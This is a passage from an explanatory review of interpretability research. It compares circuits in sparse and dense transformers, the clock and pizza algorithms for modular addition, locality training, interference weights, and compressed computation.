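The attention heads had a much higher average overlap, 0.666, but this was mostly an artifact of how Sheng and Fu ranked them. They scored each head by the number of selected connections that pass through it, and many heads tied. They listed tied heads in numerical order, so the same low-numbered heads tended to enter both lists.

Suppose 100 heads tie for ten places in each model. Choosing them in numerical order puts heads 1 to 10 on both lists and gives a perfect overlap of 1, even if the models have nothing in common. If the ties are broken at random, the lists share about one head on average, for an overlap of roughly 0.05. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the sparse-dense overlap fell from 0.666 to 0.028, with the circuits and scores unchanged. The original figures were already suspect because the same ranking gave two dense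 models an overlap of only 0.563, and it would be surprising if a dense model really resembled a sparse one more than it resembled another dense one.

Sheng and Fu also ranked the heads by how much the loss changed when they disabled each one. The average overlap between the ten most important heads in each model was 0.00585, close to the 0.00534 expected by chance. The models would score 0.00585 if they shared one head on one of the nine tasks and none on the other eight. A separate method for ranking individual weights found no overlap in the top ten.

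### Why a shared algorithm is still possible

These near-zero scores are not strong evidence that the models use different algorithms. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 5 in one model generally doesn't correspond to head 5 in a separately trained one. Two models with exactly the same algorithm could therefore score no better than chance. Draye and colleagues' comparison largely avoids this problem because their sparse model inherited its heads from the dense one. For separately trained models, researchers can match heads by what they attend to, as Bali and colleagues did across seeds.

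Grouping connections by layer and type also avoids the numbering problem, but it still requires each step to occur in the same layer of both models. If the dense model retrieves a fact in layer 3 and the sparse model retrieves it in layer 4, the connections for this same step fall into different groups.

Differences in circuit size can also lower the score. In the letter-copying task, Draye and colleagues' circuits had 9 heads in the sparse model and 61 in the dense one. Even if all 9 were among the 61, the Jaccard index would be only 9/61, or about 0.15. A sparse model might use one head for a job that a dense model divides among several. The algorithm would then be the same, but most of the dense heads would have no match.

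Two circuits from the same model can differ as much as circuits from two different models. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied how a small GPT-2 chooses a singular or plural verb after phrases such as "The book on the table". They found a circuit for each prompt and compared the circuits across different wordings. The wordings fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Sparse training did not clearly solve this problem. A comparison between a sparse and a dense model should therefore use identical prompts and report how much each model's circuits change with the wording.

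Matching individual weights by function would be harder still. Even among weights with a large effect on the loss, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could describe only 0–3% in dense models, compared with up to 20–30% in sparse ones.

Sheng and Fu did find a similarity at a coarser level. In one proof of "(p and q) or r", both models read information from the text, use an attention head to select what is relevant, and write the result to the residual stream. MLPs then raise the scores of the right commands. These steps happen in the same order in both models, although the components differ. This is weak evidence, though, because many transformer circuits fit that description. The string-closing circuit, which solves a different problem, also fits it except for the final MLP step.

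A more informative test is to remove the components that seem to carry out a particular step and see which abilities are lost, since this doesn't require the numbering to match. Sheng and Fu did something close to this by disabling the components that appeared in a circuit for combined proofs but not in the circuits for the simpler proofs. On goals of the form "(p and q) and r", accuracy fell from 99.5% in both models to 40.5% in the sparse model and 99.0% in the dense model. Apparently, only the sparse model needed extra components to nest one "and" inside another.

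This apparent difference in method may not be due to sparsity. In another pair of models, trained on different data and without reinforcement learning, the same intervention reduced the accuracy of both the dense and the sparse model to zero.

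## Can a training constraint change the algorithm a network learns?

A single change to the architecture can alter how a small network does arithmetic. Researchers disagree about whether the result is a different algorithm or the same algorithm carried out differently. Arithmetic is a cleaner test than language because researchers know several possible methods in advance and can change one constraint at a time.

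### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. Many of the networks represented each number as a point on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, and combined the two points in one of two ways.

Take 2 + 4 on a 12-hour clock. Each hour covers 30 degrees, so 2 sits at 60 degrees and 4 at 120.

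The *clock* algorithm adds the angles. The total is 180 degrees, which is the position of 6. This is the rotation method that Chughtai and colleagues described. A network stores each point as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, so adding angles requires multiplication:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

For 60 and 120 degrees, the product of the cosines minus the product of the sines is 0.5 × (−0.5) − 0.87 × 0.87, or about −1, which is the cosine of their sum, 180 degrees. An attention head can multiply these numbers because it scales the value it copies by a weight that also depends on the tokens.

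The *pizza* algorithm averages the two points. The midpoint between 2 and 4 lies at 90 degrees, 0.87 from the centre of a circle with radius 1. The answer, 6, lies at 180 degrees, so the network still has to double the angle. The sum 8 + 10 also gives 6, but its midpoint lies at 270 degrees, directly opposite the first. Doubling 270 gives 540, which is the same direction as 180. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the circle, which give the algorithm its name.

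A network can double a direction without multiplying its inputs together, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for any angle t, and ordinary neurons can easily compute absolute values. For example, the average of 2 and 4 has coordinates 0 and 0.87, so the formula gives |0| − |0.87| = −0.87, which points towards 180 degrees.

If w is the angle between consecutive numbers, the two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

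clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The pizza score has an extra factor, the length of the average, which is 0.87 for 2 and 4. For 0 and 6, which are opposite each other on the circle, the average is the centre and its length is zero, so every candidate scores zero. The numbers 1 and 7 are also opposite, so they produce the same scores even though their sum is 8 rather than 6. The pizza algorithm therefore can't add opposite pairs from this circle, whereas the clock algorithm adds them as easily as any others.

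Trained networks get around this by using several circles with different spacings, called frequencies. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but 0 and 29 come close. On a circle with the numbers in their usual order, they are about 177 degrees apart, and their average has a length of only 0.03. On a circle that doubles every angle, they are 6 degrees apart, and the length is almost 1. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while a clock network with three circles still scored 100%.

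### Switching between the two

The pizza network had constant attention. Its heads gave every token the same fixed weight, so they could add the two points but not multiply them. The clock network had ordinary attention. To see what happens in between, Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds:

attention used = α × learned attention + (1 − α) × constant attention

The networks mostly learned the pizza algorithm at low values of α and the clock algorithm at high values, with a sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed a higher α before they learned the clock, perhaps because their larger linear layers could do more of the computation without attention.

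This is good evidence that a constraint can select a network's method. Zhong and colleagues varied a single setting, and the method changed even though the task stayed the same and all the networks in the comparison reached 100% accuracy on held-out sums. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) likewise fixed a transformer's attention at one third for each of three tokens. All ten training runs still reached 100% on modular addition, without the long delay that usually comes before such networks generalise.

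The difference between the clock and the pizza shows up in the networks' scores. The pizza formula predicts that the right answer will score lower when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues compared how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same gap to how much it varies overall. A result of 0 means that the gap completely determines the score. The result was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. When they isolated each of the constant-attention network's three circles, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

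Networks also learn solutions to this task other than the clock and the pizza. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved it arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for transformers with two to four layers. The others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

### The case for a single algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm, meaning a template that fixes the main steps and leaves the details open.

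Their template comes from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks one remainder problem into smaller ones. For example, since 12 is 3 × 4, we can find 2 + 4 modulo 12 from its remainders when divided by 3 and by 4. The answer leaves remainder 0 when divided by 3, so it is 0, 3, 6 or 9. It also leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4, and of those four numbers only 6 does.

The number 59 is prime, so it doesn't break down like this. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate versions of the lists, each made up of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. Each neuron is active when the answer falls within its stretch of a circle. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another, so a few circles together identify one answer. Their theory predicts that the number of circles grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and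 they confirmed this across a wide range of moduli.

They also found that the first layer's neurons follow the same pattern in ordinary-attention transformers, constant-attention transformers and plain MLPs. Each neuron's input is roughly the sum of two waves of the same frequency, one depending on the first number and the other on the second. In networks trained to add modulo 66, which is not prime, all the architectures tended to learn circles that correspond to exact lists. This supports the comparison with the theorem, but the template is so broad that almost any network combining several circles would fit it.

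Architecture still affects how many frequencies a network learns. MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn nearly all the available frequencies, of which there are 29 for a modulus of 59. Adding a trainable embedding or another layer reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

Some of the same researchers later made a stronger claim. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, doesn't occur naturally in trained networks. They examined the input to the first MLP layer in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the pairs of numbers formed a filled disc, as they should if the network adds the two points, whereas a clock should have produced only the rim.

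They then compared 703 trained networks by finding the pair of numbers that activated each neuron most. With either kind of attention, the two numbers were usually equal or nearly equal. The distribution of pairs differed only slightly between the two kinds, but the difference was statistically clear.

Changing how the network receives its input had a much larger effect. When an MLP received the two numbers' embeddings side by side instead of added together, it kept the two points separate, and the pairs formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut). The pair 0 and 6 lands on the same spot as the pair 1 and 7 on the disc but on a different spot on the torus, so the network can distinguish them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as a form of the same solution, because adding the two points flattens the torus into the disc.

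### How the verdict depends on the level of description

The networks with ordinary and constant attention are the same by some standards and different by others.

| What is compared | Ordinary and constant attention |
|---|---|
| Answers | Same: all correct on held-out sums |
| Effect of the gap on the right answer's score | Different: 0.85 and 0.17 on Zhong and colleagues' measure |
| Input to the first MLP layer | Nearly the same, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
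| Abstract template | Same, according to McCracken and colleagues |

The dispute is partly factual, since the clock and the disc can't both describe the same layer of the same network. It is also about what counts as an algorithm, and researchers still use the names differently. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) presents the clock and the pizza as separate solutions but also cites the unified account. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes the standard transformer as using the clock.

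The right level of description depends on what one wants to predict. The shared template correctly predicts that a network will use only a few circles. The pizza formula predicts which sums will be hardest if some of those circles stop working, which the template does not. Similarly, the bracket-counting circuit was useful because its averaging step predicted particular mistakes. A description that treated averaging and counting as the same algorithm would not have predicted them.

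McCracken and colleagues cite a later study of one of Chughtai and colleagues' tasks, combining reorderings of objects. Under the same training conditions, the study found that the networks tracked which groups of related elements the inputs belonged to, rather than multiplying matrices. Agreement on an algorithm, such as the agreement among ordinary dense networks described earlier, can therefore depend on the researchers' interpretation as well as on the networks.

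### Constraints that change the circuit but not the algorithm

Training can also change how many neurons carry out a computation without changing the computation itself. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks to add modulo 31, with 256 neurons in each of two hidden layers. After ordinary training, the first layer used the equivalent of about 154 neurons, judging by the strength of their outgoing connections. Weight decay had gradually switched off the neurons that received only weak learning signals.

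Sager and colleagues rescaled the signals so that each neuron in the layer received a signal of the same size, and the equivalent of 254 neurons stayed in use. The networks trained with and without rescaling added the numbers using the same kind of waves, and rescaling lowered test accuracy only from 99.8% to 97.6%. The difference in the number of neurons used was much larger in a layer of 2,048 neurons, where 332 were in use after ordinary training and 2,046 after rescaling. The algorithm was the same by the researchers' tests, but rescaling made the circuit about six times as large.

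Gao and colleagues found that weight-sparse circuits are about 16 times smaller than dense ones, but this is not evidence of a different algorithm. The two papers' measures of size are not directly comparable, since one counts active neurons and the other counts connections left after pruning. But Sager and colleagues also report that the size of the pruned circuit varied several-fold with the training set-up while the algorithm stayed the same.

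Other constraints move computation from one part of a network to another. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) trained one-layer transformers to add 7 to a three-digit number, one digit at a time. Some had an ordinary MLP, and others had a mixture-of-experts layer that used one of its four experts for each token. All learned the task perfectly. When Smithline and Mascioli disabled the MLPs, accuracy fell to 12% in the ordinary model but only to 44% in the mixture-of-experts model, so attention did more of the computation in the mixture-of-experts model.

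Two further tests helped explain why. Sending tokens to experts at random during training gave 49%, so the experts did not need to specialise. A single MLP as small as one expert gave 24%, so small size accounted for only some of the shift. The mixture-of-experts layer could also learn the whole task when attention stayed frozen at its random starting weights. The constraint therefore didn't force attention to do the extra work, but attention still ended up doing it after training.

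The effect was much smaller for modular addition, where disabling the MLPs left the mixture-of-experts model with 7.5% accuracy and the ordinary one with 1.3%. When the task was counting repeated tokens, neither model could work without its MLPs. Smithline and Mascioli cite earlier research in which small architectural changes switched a transformer between two counting strategies, one that relied on attention to compare tokens and another that relied on the MLP to keep an inventory of them. That switch is closer to a change of algorithm than their own result, which mainly shows a change in which part of the network does the computation.

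A penalty can reorganise a language model's circuits too. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) penalised correlations between the signals that a model's units combine. The average number of later units that read a given concept fell from 21 to 1.4, while the number of signals needed to reconstruct a unit's input rose from 2 to 15. The model predicted text about as well as before. These changes don't establish that the model used different steps for any particular task, even though its circuits would look very different on a diagram.

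### Locality training

Locality training penalises long connections, so it might be expected to favour algorithms that split into separate parts. In brain-inspired modular training, Liu and colleagues gave each connection this cost:

cost = (A × sideways distance + y) × |weight|

The sideways distance runs from 0, for a neuron directly above another, to 1, for neurons at opposite ends of neighbouring layers. The constant y is the gap between layers, and A sets how much sideways distance matters. The modular addition experiments used A = 2 and y = 0.5, so the penalty per unit of weight is 0.5 for a connection straight up to the next layer and 2.5 for one that spans the full width of the network.

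Ordinary training can get stuck with a long connection, because weakening it would hurt the network's predictions before a shorter one has grown to replace it. Swapping neurons avoids this. Every 200 steps, the procedure ranks the neurons in each layer by the total size of their weights. It then takes the highest-ranked neurons in turn and, for each, makes the swap within its layer that reduces wiring the most.

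#### What the networks learned

The locality-trained MLP reached 100% accuracy on modular addition, as did one trained without the method. The locality-trained MLP had three visible modules. Two represented the numbers as circles, and the third arranged them in a three-dimensional bow tie. Removing any one module reduced accuracy to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare the arrangement to voting, in which the modules correct each other's errors.

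Something similar happens without a locality penalty. Zhong and colleagues' pizza network also combined several circles because a single circle made too many mistakes, and some of their ordinary networks had three-dimensional arrangements too. The penalty made this structure easier to see by lining up each circle with individual neurons, which removed the need to search through combinations of them. The voting experiment concerns how the modules work together, so it doesn't settle which method each module used to add.

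Adding random noise of about one millionth to the starting weights also noticeably changed the wiring between the second hidden layer and the output. The number of modules varied with the seed, although it was usually odd. A diagram of one such network is therefore a poor guide to the detailed wiring of another, even one trained in the same way.

A network trained to combine reorderings of four objects used only nine embedding neurons. Liu and colleagues took this as support for the matrix method described by Chughtai and colleagues, because a reordering of four objects can be written as a 3 × 3 matrix, which has nine entries. But when they checked, they found that the nine activations were not simply the matrix entries in another form. Several neurons instead tracked groups of related reorderings, which fits the later study cited by McCracken and colleagues better than the matrix method.

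Locality training can make a network small enough to write out as a formula. One network computed x² as

−1.33x + 1.84σ(1.53x), where σ(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z))

For x = 0.8 this gives 0.68, close to the correct 0.64. For x = 2, outside the training range of −1 to 1, it gives 2.7 instead of 4. An ordinary network might fail there too, but predicting the error from its weights would be much harder.

The clearest hint of a change in representation came from a small transformer trained with a locality penalty. It had to work out a slope from one example, such as "when x is 0.5, y is 1", and apply it to a new value of x. Earlier work had found that ordinary transformers encode this information linearly, so a weighted sum of activations recovers it. In this transformer, pairs of neurons encoded the slope nonlinearly. However, Liu and colleagues had also simplified the task to a single variable and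 a single example, so the penalty may not be the reason for the difference.

#### Automated circuit discovery

*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested whether the method makes circuits easier to find. Nainani trained MLPs to recognise handwritten digits, then searched for the neurons that detect closed circles, which distinguish an 8 from a 3, and straight lines, which distinguish a 4 from a 9. To find them, Nainani ran the network on a pair of images and copied activations from one run into the other to see which neurons changed the result. The table shows how much the circuit's output scores differ from the full network's (lower is better) and the circuit's sparsity, from 0 to 1.

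| Training | Difference, circles | Difference, lines | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.94 | 7.12 | 0.86 |
| Weight penalty only | 2.34 | 1.38 | 0.96 |
| Locality training | 1.27 | 1.33 | 0.98–0.99 |

Most of the improvement came from the plain weight penalty. Locality helped further with circles, but for lines the two results were well within each other's margins of error. The search was only about 2% faster than in the ordinary network. Nainani's results show that a locality-trained network has smaller circuits that match its outputs better. They don't show whether it recognises digits by a different method from an ordinary network, and they cover only small MLPs and one set of images.

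#### Modules by function and by location

If a locality penalty creates visible modules, it may have produced new specialised groups of neurons or moved the neurons in each existing group closer together. *Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023) studied this in recurrent networks, which process a sequence by repeatedly updating the same set of neurons. It used 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments, and many of the tasks share subtasks.

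Earlier studies had found that ordinary recurrent networks trained on such tasks already form functional modules, groups of neurons that are active in the same subtasks, but that these neurons are scattered around the network. With locality training, neurons with similar functions also sat next to each other. The researchers tested this by comparing each trained network with 10,000 versions in which they had shuffled the positions of the important neurons. The locality-trained network was clearly more organised than its shuffled versions, while networks trained with no penalty or a plain weight penalty looked no more organised than theirs.

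So the penalty's distinctive effect was to change where the neurons were. This makes a network easier to read, but it is weak evidence for a new algorithm, because moving a neuron together with its connections doesn't change the computation. Visible separation also doesn't guarantee separate functions. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) found that networks with fairly separate groups could have almost no specialisation, and that only very sparse connections between the groups ensured specialisation.

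#### Later work, including language models

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extended the connection-length penalty to agents that learn by trial and error. In language models, researchers have mostly used a related method that encourages neighbouring units to have similar activations. *TopoLM* (2024) treats this as an easily computed substitute for measuring wiring length. Its model was somewhat worse at predicting text than a model trained without the spatial penalty, with a validation loss of 3.075 compared with 2.966.

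*TopoNets* (2025) reports a smaller drop in performance. Its 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo performed about as well as the ordinary version, and its larger models came close to their ordinary counterparts. *Topoformer* (2025) changed the attention operations in a version of BERT. Units with similar responses formed visible clusters, which did not appear in a control model trained the same way on the same data. These results concern performance and layout, so they don't show whether the models solve any language task by different steps than ordinary models do.

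### Has weight sparsity changed the algorithm in a language model?

Constant attention is the best-supported example of a constraint that changes the steps of a computation, at least if we describe them in as much detail as Zhong and colleagues do. Giving an MLP its inputs side by side also changes what the first layer represents. Nobody has shown a comparable change from weight sparsity in a language model. The reorganised heads and edges in Draye and colleagues' sparse-attention models could reflect either a new algorithm or the old one running on different components.

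Weight sparsity might change the algorithm less than constant attention does, because it doesn't remove any operation. A head with constant attention can't multiply two inputs, whereas a weight-sparse transformer still has working attention and MLPs, but with fewer connections. However, the modular addition networks also switched algorithms at intermediate values of α, where attention was weaker but still available. Restricting an operation without removing it may therefore be enough to change the algorithm.

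If a weight-sparse model and a dense model used different algorithms, the cause could be the sparse model's extra width rather than its missing weights. Changing the width moved the boundary between the clock and pizza algorithms, and weight-sparse models are often much wider than the dense models in the same study. Drori's had between 8 and 32 times as many residual channels.

A direct test would keep the width and data fixed, train a series of models with fewer and fewer nonzero weights, and look for a sudden change in their pattern of mistakes. Modular addition would be a good place to start, because researchers already have measures that distinguish the proposed algorithms. For language, the bracket task is a candidate, since averaging causes distinctive mistakes.

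## Is a dense model a compressed version of a sparse one?

If dense models are compressed versions of larger sparse ones, sparse circuits have a good chance of explaining them. Gao and colleagues describe superposition as a dense model approximating the computations of a much larger, untangled sparse network. On this theory, dense neurons and weights are hard to interpret because each does several jobs that separate neurons and weights would do in the larger network.

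The theory has some support, since dense networks show side effects of packing many features into few dimensions. But a direct attempt to recover the larger network from a small transformer left millions of connections, and recent studies of large dense models suggest that their neurons are less tangled than the theory assumes. Even if the theory is right, it implies only that some sparse network underlies the dense one, and a sparse model trained from scratch may be a different network.

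### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has to store three features but has only two numbers to store them in. It can give each feature an arrow in a plane, with 120 degrees between neighbouring arrows:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores the active features by adding their arrows. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of this sum and the feature's own arrow, which means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. Each arrow's dot product is 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others.

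If only feature 1 is active, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Neurons that replace negative sums with zero turn these into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come out at half strength.

This trade-off is worthwhile when features are rarely active together. Suppose each of three features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. A network that stored only two of them, at right angles, would miss the third on 1 input in 100. A network that stored all three as overlapping arrows would make mistakes only when at least two were active, which happens on about 3 inputs in 10,000.

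The overlap also creates misleading connections. Suppose feature 1 represents French text and feature 2 represents an open bracket. The connection of −0.5 between them exists only because they share a plane. It would be zero in a larger network with a separate dimension for each feature. Researchers call such a connection an *interference weight*. Someone who looked only at the weight would conclude that French text suppresses open brackets, but that rule doesn't help the network do its task.

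The same problem occurs in language models on a larger scale. Features in one part of the model influence later features through the residual stream. If the stream has fewer channels than the model has features, many unrelated features will appear connected.

### Telling interference from useful connections

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) considers two definitions of interference. The first compares each connection with its ideal value in the larger network. In the example, the ideal value is 0 and the observed value is −0.5, so all of it is interference. The second is based on how the loss changes when the connection is removed. If we delete the −0.5 between features 1 and 2, the network reads both at full strength when they are active together, so the connection was harmful. The definitions agree here but can differ in other cases, and only the second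 can be applied without knowing the larger network.

In a note they call very preliminary, Olah and colleagues trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions and compared two that differed in their random seed. The useful connections were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Agreement between separately trained models might therefore help identify useful connections. However, each feature in these toy networks only has to reproduce itself, so both networks have the same useful connections by design, which might not be true of two language models.

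A strong connection is not necessarily useful. When the researchers packed 128 features into 16 dimensions and gave them a more complicated set of connections, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cut-off could separate them.

They also came to doubt the assumption that each weight in the compressed network is a sum of weights from the larger one. Suppose a network must double each of two features but has only one dimension, so it stores one feature as a positive number and the other as a negative number. A single weight of 2 doubles both, whereas adding the two features' separate weights would give 4 and quadruple them. Compression can make features share a weight, and we can't tell from the shared weight how many separate weights it replaced.

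### Interference in a trained transformer

Turner and colleagues looked for interference in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on English text and code. The model is small enough to list every direct connection between its tokens, positions, features and output scores. The features come from a *transcoder*, a separately trained network that imitates an MLP block with units that are easier to interpret, few of which are active at a time. The list has about 331 million connections, far more than the model has parameters, because connections that share channels in the transformer each get their own entry.

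The transformer can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". Yet the strongest direct connection from "IN" to any output score raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection can only make the predictions worse. It does little damage because other parts of the transformer lower the score of "utions" enough to compensate.

To find such connections systematically, Turner and colleagues measured two quantities:

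- **Effectiveness** is how much removing the connection would change the output probabilities. They estimate it with the KL divergence.
- **Helpfulness** is how much removing the connection raises the loss. If the loss falls instead, the connection is harmful.

The connection from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness put "T" first and "E" second, both sensible continuations in capitalised text. Ranking by strength gave less consistent results. The strongest connections from a feature for Chinese text were helpful and led to parts of Chinese characters, but those from a feature for the ends of French and other European words led to Arabic script.

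Across the whole transformer, the most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, while moderately effective ones were some helpful and some harmful. Many of the others did almost nothing. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by about 0.01, equivalent to lowering the probability of a typical correct token by about 1%. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

These results show that a trained transformer contains interference weights, as the theory predicts. They give less support to the idea of a sparse network underneath. In a random sample of connections, 47.6% were helpful on average, although many helped only slightly. Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.4% of connections provide 90% of the total benefit, and the most helpful 13.6% provide 99%. Even the 2.4% amounts to about 8 million connections, nearly three times the number of parameters in the transformer.

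They suspect that the problem is their list of features, since the same network can look dense when described with one set of features and sparse with another. For example, if any of 1,000 word endings can precede any of 1,000 word beginnings, connecting every ending to every beginning takes a million connections. If the list also includes the general features "ending" and "beginning", about 2,000 connections are enough: one for each specific ending or beginning, plus one between the two general features.

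This explanation is reasonable, and the transcoder did contain some features with mixed meanings. But it makes the theory hard to refute, because researchers can always blame a failure to find a sparse network on the wrong choice of features. A set of features for which most connections were useless would be better evidence. Researchers might also be able to study the interference by pairing a sparse model with a particular dense one through learned maps.

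### Compressing a sparse layer on purpose

Another way to test the theory is to start with a sparse layer and compress it. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) does this with a five-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons. The model makes their activations sparse, rather than its weights, by keeping the 8 largest activations for each token and setting the rest to zero.

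The sparse model's neurons are easier to interpret than those of the dense models. For each of 100 neurons, a language model wrote a description based on the text that activated it most, then used the description to predict whether each of 20 other passages would activate the neuron. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 67% for neurons in a dense model of the same width, 60% for neurons in a narrower dense model with the same prediction loss, and 50% for guessing. So the neurons are easier to interpret mainly because the model is sparse, not because it is wide.

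The circuits are also small. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model still gives "eat" 95% of its usual probability when all but 11 of its MLP neurons are set to zero. Circuits of at most 50 neurons met the same standard on 14 of 15 further prompts, and the median circuit had 12. Each circuit explains a single prompt, not a whole task.

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and levels of sparsity, and found that the loss roughly follows

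loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256, and K is the number that may be active at once. By this formula, a layer that cuts its active neurons from 64 to 8 needs to be only about 2.3 times wider to keep the same loss. This fits the theory, which requires a wide sparse network to do the work of a narrower dense one. The dense model with the same loss as the main sparse model had only 1,024 neurons per layer.

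#### From 8,192 neurons to 1,024

The researchers then trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of the sparse model's middle layer. The copy was fairly accurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.078, where 0 would be perfect.

To find which dense neurons had taken over each sparse neuron's work, they averaged every dense neuron's activation over the tokens on which the sparse neuron was active. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the total. In the other direction, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of a dense neuron's activity. Most of this difference follows from the sizes of the two layers. If 8,192 sparse neurons each map to 20 dense ones, there are 163,840 links, or an average of 160 for each of the 1,024 dense neurons. The informative result is that each sparse neuron maps to only about 20 dense neurons, not hundreds.

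The dense neurons had mixed meanings, as the theory predicts. The four sparse neurons that most influence one dense neuron respond to "own", "they", "together" and "upon", and help predict different kinds of words. For example, the "own" neuron helps predict words for body parts, and the "upon" neuron helps predict expressions of time.

The dense layer's weights also partly resembled those of the sparse layer. For each dense neuron, Korznikov and colleagues averaged the weights of the sparse neurons it drew on, counting the main ones more heavily. They compared this average with the dense neuron's weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was typically 0.60, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the matches between dense and sparse neurons.

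They conclude that a mixed neuron's weights are a linear combination of those of the sparse features it encodes, but the numbers support a weaker claim. Squaring 0.60 gives 0.36, so the average accounts for only about a third of the dense weights' squared length. The rest could reflect the kind of weight sharing that Olah and colleagues describe, which a simple average would miss.

Sparse neurons that were often active together also mapped to similar sets of dense neurons. Their distributions differed by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), compared with 0.44 for neurons that tended not to be active together. Some of this similarity comes from the method, because when two sparse neurons are active on many of the same tokens, their averages are calculated partly from the same data.

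The larger limitation is that the dense layer learned only to copy the sparse one. It had only 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of 8,192, so it could hardly avoid mixing them. A layer of the same size trained directly on stories could represent fewer, broader concepts. The experiment therefore shows what a compressed sparse layer looks like, but not that ordinary dense layers are compressed sparse layers. A useful next test would be to apply the same analysis to the dense model with the matching loss, which also has 1,024 neurons per layer but never copied a sparse model.

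### A dense circuit without a sparse one inside it

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a small network on a task with an obvious sparse solution, but the network learned a dense one. The network receives 100 binary inputs, three of which are on at a time. For each of the 4,950 possible pairs, it has to compute the AND, which is whether both inputs are on.

With enough neurons, each pair could have its own. That neuron would add only the pair's two inputs and subtract 1, which gives a positive number only when both are on. But the network typically had only 1,000 neurons, so pairs had to share neurons. A final layer computed each answer as a weighted sum of the neurons' activations.

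After training, each neuron's weights take only two values. In a representative case, about three quarters of the inputs have a weight of 0.1 and the rest −0.25, in no apparent pattern. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups according to their weights on the two inputs. The table shows each group's activation if we add a constant of 0.05 to every neuron and ignore the other 98 inputs.

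| Inputs that are on | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 and −0.25 | −0.25 and 0.1 | −0.25 and −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To compute AND, the final layer adds the two outer columns, subtracts the two middle ones and multiplies by 4. If both inputs are on, this gives 4 × 0.25 = 1. In every other row, the columns cancel and the answer is 0.

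In practice, the other active inputs raise some neurons and lower others, so a single neuron is unreliable. The final layer reduces this noise by averaging over each group. A different pair of inputs divides the same neurons into four different groups, so every neuron contributes to every answer.

#### Why the dense solution wins

Newgas compares this circuit with an earlier theoretical design in which most weights are zero and only neurons connected to both inputs of a pair contribute to the answer for that pair. If 1 in 10 weights is nonzero, only about 1 in 100 neurons is connected to both inputs, so a network with 1,000 neurons averages over about ten of them for each answer. The dense network averages over all 1,000, although each of its neurons is noisier.

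If m is the number of inputs, s the number that are on and d the number of neurons, the variance of the error grows roughly in proportion to

dense: s² / d

sparse: s / (√d × log² m)

As the network grows, the dense circuit is more accurate as long as s grows more slowly than √d / log² m. Having few active inputs therefore favours the dense circuit. These formulas rest on approximations that Newgas does not rigorously prove.

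Ordinary training also tends to favour spreading a computation across many weights. Weight decay amounts to a penalty on squared weights, so one weight of 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while ten weights of 0.1, which also sum to 1, add only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1.

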